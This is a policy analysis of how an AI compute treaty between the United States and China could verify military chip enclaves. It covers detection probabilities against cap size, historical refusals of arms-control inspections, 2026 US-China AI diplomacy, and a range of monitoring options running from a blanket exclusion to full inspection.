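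In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The second round succeeded with much narrower inspections, including monitoring at the factory gates. But the Soviet position had also changed. Soviet political leaders had decided that their military was resisting inspectors mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence.

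That case also shows a weakness in the evidence. Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspections largely by what officials said about it, and officials may cite spying when they have other reasons to refuse. The limit a state declares may therefore not be its real one.

### How the size of the cap affects the monitoring needed

The formula suggests that states could accept lighter monitoring if they also accepted a smaller cap. Take the running example with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a period of 30 days. Suppose that a forbidden model would be worth five times what the deal saves (G = 5S), and ignore discounting and the cost of the attempt. The model treats success as a matter of chance, so a run that takes 234 days has roughly a 30 in 234 chance of finishing in any one period, or 13%. The formula then simplifies to:

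τ ≥ 4λ ÷ (1 − λ)

| Cap in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of detection needed every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 936 days | 3% | 13% |
| 2,500 | 468 days | 6% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 234 days | 13% | 59% |
| 7,500 | 156 days | 19% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 117 days | 26% | Over 100%, so impossible |

The factor of five is invented and nobody could measure the real one, so only the pattern is informative. Halving the cap from 5,000 chips to 2,500 more than halves the chance of detection the inspecting side needs. With a cap above about 7,800 chips, even perfect monthly detection would not deter the host, because the host would be too likely to finish before being caught.

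At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the inspecting side would need the same 59% chance of detection about every seven hours, which would amount to permanent inspection.

At the higher threshold, the inspecting side would still need a 33% chance each month of detecting the slow, 390-day run that monthly power readings could miss. Signed quarterly totals would work better than power readings, because the run would exceed the yearly limit on operations after about 195 days and the next report would show the excess.

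Coe and Vaynman's model covers the danger of exposure but not the value of the military work that a state gives up when it accepts a cap. They acknowledge a similar gap for treaties that restrict useful civilian activity. For an enclave, the host's decision depends on both costs:

benefit from the rival's restraint > harm from exposure + value of lost military work

Generals who credit AI with the pace of their strikes will not readily give up chips, because the lost work could be considerable. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days.

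Outsiders can see little of the AI on American classified networks, according to the same analysis. Even some members of Congress struggle to get complete technical details. The Senate would probably resist a treaty that gave Chinese inspectors a better view than its own members have.

### Refusals in past negotiations

States have refused inspections before they joined a treaty, reserved a right to refuse them after joining, and blocked inspectors who had already arrived. Secrecy was only part of the reason each time.

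The best-known refusal to join came during the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, but the Arms Control Association notes that he would permit at most two or three. By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven.

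The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a misunderstanding that made it harder to close the small gap between three and seven inspections. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in private conversations, without an interpreter. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to accept the lower "offer", and Kennedy told him that Dean had not made it. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would permit no inspections.

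The governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In effect, they excluded the activity they could not check from outside. The following month, American agencies began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. A blanket military exclusion in an AI treaty could similarly lead states to move forbidden training into the enclaves.

Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, so secrecy clearly mattered. But he abandoned even his own offer of three, which suggests that a compromise at five might not have saved the wider ban. American military leaders wanted to keep testing too.

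In July 2001 the United States refused a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Its delegation said the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and business secrets at risk. By refusing, it also gave up visits to Russian laboratories, even though the Soviet Union had run a huge secret weapons programme in breach of the convention.

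Secrecy was again only one of several obstacles. Daley (2026), in War on the Rocks, lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls among the reasons the talks failed. The technology made these disputes harder to settle, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI chips are equally versatile, and a government would have the same two reasons to refuse inspections if it expected them to reveal secrets and fail to catch cheats.

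A state can join a treaty but use its own law to limit inspections, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the 1998 act that implemented it in the United States lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The act also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had to use this power against one.

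Secrecy explains the President's power better than it explains the whole act, which also responded to worries about business secrets and searches of private property. The United States still admits routine inspectors, so the provision has not made the convention useless. But any other state could copy it, and a government that suspected a violation could not rely on getting into the site it most wanted to see. Treaty drafters should expect governments to write similar provisions for their enclaves, whether or not the treaty allows them.

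Iraq went further and blocked inspectors on its own territory. The United Nations had imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. That office had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had reason to go there. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, which gave him a reason to keep inspectors out.

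American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons. They had some reason for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years and planned to resume its work once sanctions ended. Still, a refusal at an enclave could be misread. If a host refuses a visit because a military operation is under way, its rival may conclude that the host is training a forbidden model.

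A treaty that excludes more sites from inspection can avoid such confrontations, but the exclusion can also be too wide for the inspecting side to accept. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and Iran would probably have refused to grant it. When President Trump left the deal in 2018, he cited the lack of access to military sites among its faults.

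### What Washington and Beijing have said

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and made general promises about human control. As reported, none of their agreements lets either country inspect the other's military computers.

The first official US-China talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

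The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents after President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. In its own statement, China supported further dialogue and said that people must keep control of AI. The article notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification.

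Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges could give officials some practice sharing technical information, but they would not open an enclave to inspection.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans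 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Chip counts and power readings could not verify a promise to leave decisions to officers. To confirm that an officer had really made a decision, inspectors would have to examine the military's orders and software, which would expose far more than checking a limit on training would.

The United States has sent contradictory signals. Trump said both countries want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect competition between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad, according to The Straits Times'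 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The chip restrictions weaken the American case for inspections. If Washington believes it can hold China back without a treaty, it will see less to gain from Chinese restraint and will accept less exposure in return. Beijing has often treated those same restrictions as the main problem, so it might demand their removal before it discusses its enclaves. Both points are inferences from policy on other subjects.

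Former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, the two countries could not agree for now even to a declared cap without checks.

### Whether better monitoring makes refusal more likely

Better instruments should make it easier to check an enclave without learning its secrets, but Daley argues that they can also make it harder. His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and submit them to monitoring. The agreement would reduce surprise but would not limit the runs.

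Each measure that gives one side more assurance may reveal something of strategic value about the other. If the other side restricts the measure to protect itself, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more monitoring. AI helps analysts detect violations, but it also helps them draw other conclusions from the same data. A series of total compute figures might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data using the analytical tools available ten years later.

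Daley's remedy is "filterability", a requirement that the monitoring system separate evidence of compliance from everything else and that the host be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile government. He also doubts that a leading state would join if it expected its lead to be lasting and decisive, which is close to what Trump's remark about winning implies.

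Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about technology. Talks on freezing Soviet and American missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because each side could by then count the other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors. Satellites will not show what a chip is computing, though, so they could not replace inspectors at an enclave.

Daley's argument is also weaker for some kinds of data than for others. If the sealed computers round each quarterly total to the nearest of eight possible values, four reports contain at most 12 bits of information. No future analyst can extract more than that from the reports, although other intelligence could make those 12 bits more revealing. A detailed power trace has no such limit. His argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a few fixed answers to a continuous stream of measurements, but it gives little reason to reject all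 monitoring.

A rival can also collect satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records without any treaty, so the host should count only the additional exposure the treaty causes. Panda and his co-author James McKeon warn more generally against designing verification around worst cases. That advice applies both to a host that assumes its rival will decode every figure and to an inspecting side that assumes every gap hides a forbidden run.

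### From a blanket exclusion to full inspection

The next table lists the options for the running example at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Each row adds a check to those above it, except the last, which ends the exclusion. The final column is a judgement about how the American and Chinese armed forces would respond if their governments already wanted a treaty.

| Arrangement | What other states could establish | What the host would expose | Likely response |
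|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | Accept |
| Declared cap without checks | What the host claims to have | Number, size and location of enclaves | Probably accept |
| Ledger and gate monitoring | Roughly how many chips went in | Deliveries and upgrades | Probably accept |
| Monthly power readings | Whether a fast forbidden run is likely | Long surges in activity, and the power supply | Might accept |
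| Signed quarterly totals | Whether the known chips did enough work for a forbidden run | Broad changes in workload | Might accept, once the devices exist |
| Four escorted visits a year | Number, type and wiring of chips | Layout, staff and equipment | Might refuse |
| Pass-or-fail tests of training records | Whether any recorded model passed the threshold | Little if the barrier works, models and data if it fails | Probably refuse until trials succeed |
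| Full routine inspection | What the chips are doing | Almost everything | Refuse |

Each measure in the table gives inspectors more assurance than the one above it, but does not always expose more about the host. Signed totals are better evidence of compliance than power readings, and they reveal less about daily activity. Once a trusted counter exists, a host could reasonably ask to replace its monthly power readings with sealed meter records that inspectors open only if the totals look wrong.

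Both countries would probably start to refuse at around the point where a treaty requires escorted visits, because no intelligence agency is publicly known to have let a rival's engineers into a working computer centre. A host might accept one visit before classified work begins but refuse regular visits afterwards.

Other states would refuse the terms at the top of the table, because they would gain little from a treaty that let their strongest rival hide unlimited chips. Governments with no enclaves might accept a declared cap without checks, since they have few ways to force stricter terms, but the United States and China would probably each want at least gate monitoring of the other's enclaves.

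At the 10^24 threshold, probably no limit on the exclusion would be both tight enough to guard against forbidden runs and loose enough for states to accept. Checks every few hours would be close to full inspection. A cap of 32 chips would slow a forbidden run to a year but would be too small for most military work. The parties would have to raise the threshold, give up the exclusion or leave out the states that insisted on one.

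### Terms that could move the refusal point

Reciprocity makes intrusive checks easier to defend at home, because each government gets the same access that it gives. It also discourages excessive demands, as the United States found when it considered allowing Soviet inspectors into its own factories. But equal access does not expose both sides equally, since a visit to the more advanced country's enclave could reveal useful methods, while a visit to the other's could reveal weakness. Inspectors would also learn more new information in a closed society, where less is already public.

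Equal caps are simple and look fair, but the state with the larger military AI programme would have to move more chips into the inspected inventory. Unequal caps would reduce that burden but could offend the state with the smaller allowance. The 1922 naval treaty gave Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

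The earlier calculation suggests another arrangement, in which every state would have the same two options: a cap of 5,000 chips with escorted visits, or a cap of 2,500 with only outside checks. A state that valued secrecy more than capacity could choose the lower cap. Even that option would have to include a count before the enclave opened, to give inspectors some confidence that no extra chips were inside.

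Phased tightening of the checks gives armed forces time to test the equipment and find out how much it reveals. It also lets a government postpone the hardest domestic argument. But the cap starts at its highest level and halves each year, so if the checks started light and became stricter, the first year would combine the most chips with the weakest monitoring. A safer schedule would hold the cap at 2,500 chips from the start until the signed totals worked, then lower it as algorithms improved. The risk is that a state benefits from the lenient years and leaves before the checks become strict.

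A right to withdraw can persuade a nervous government to join. In the 1963 test ban talks, the United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions in return for Soviet acceptance of a withdrawal clause. Withdrawal from an AI treaty is more dangerous than any enclave of the size discussed here, because a state with 1 million chips in its inspected inventory could reach 10^26 FLOP about 28 hours after the inspectors left. The treaty could require six months' notice and keep all monitoring in place during that period. A state could still expel the inspectors early, but this would openly break the treaty, and other governments could respond at once.

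A government may want to keep inspectors out only during a crisis, without leaving the treaty. The American chemical weapons law lets the President do this without penalty under the act itself. An AI treaty could instead let each state postpone visits for up to 60 days once a year, but count its excluded chips as running at full speed during that time. For 5,000 chips, a 60-day postponement would use about half the yearly limit on operations, so a state could refuse visits in a real emergency but not whenever they were inconvenient.
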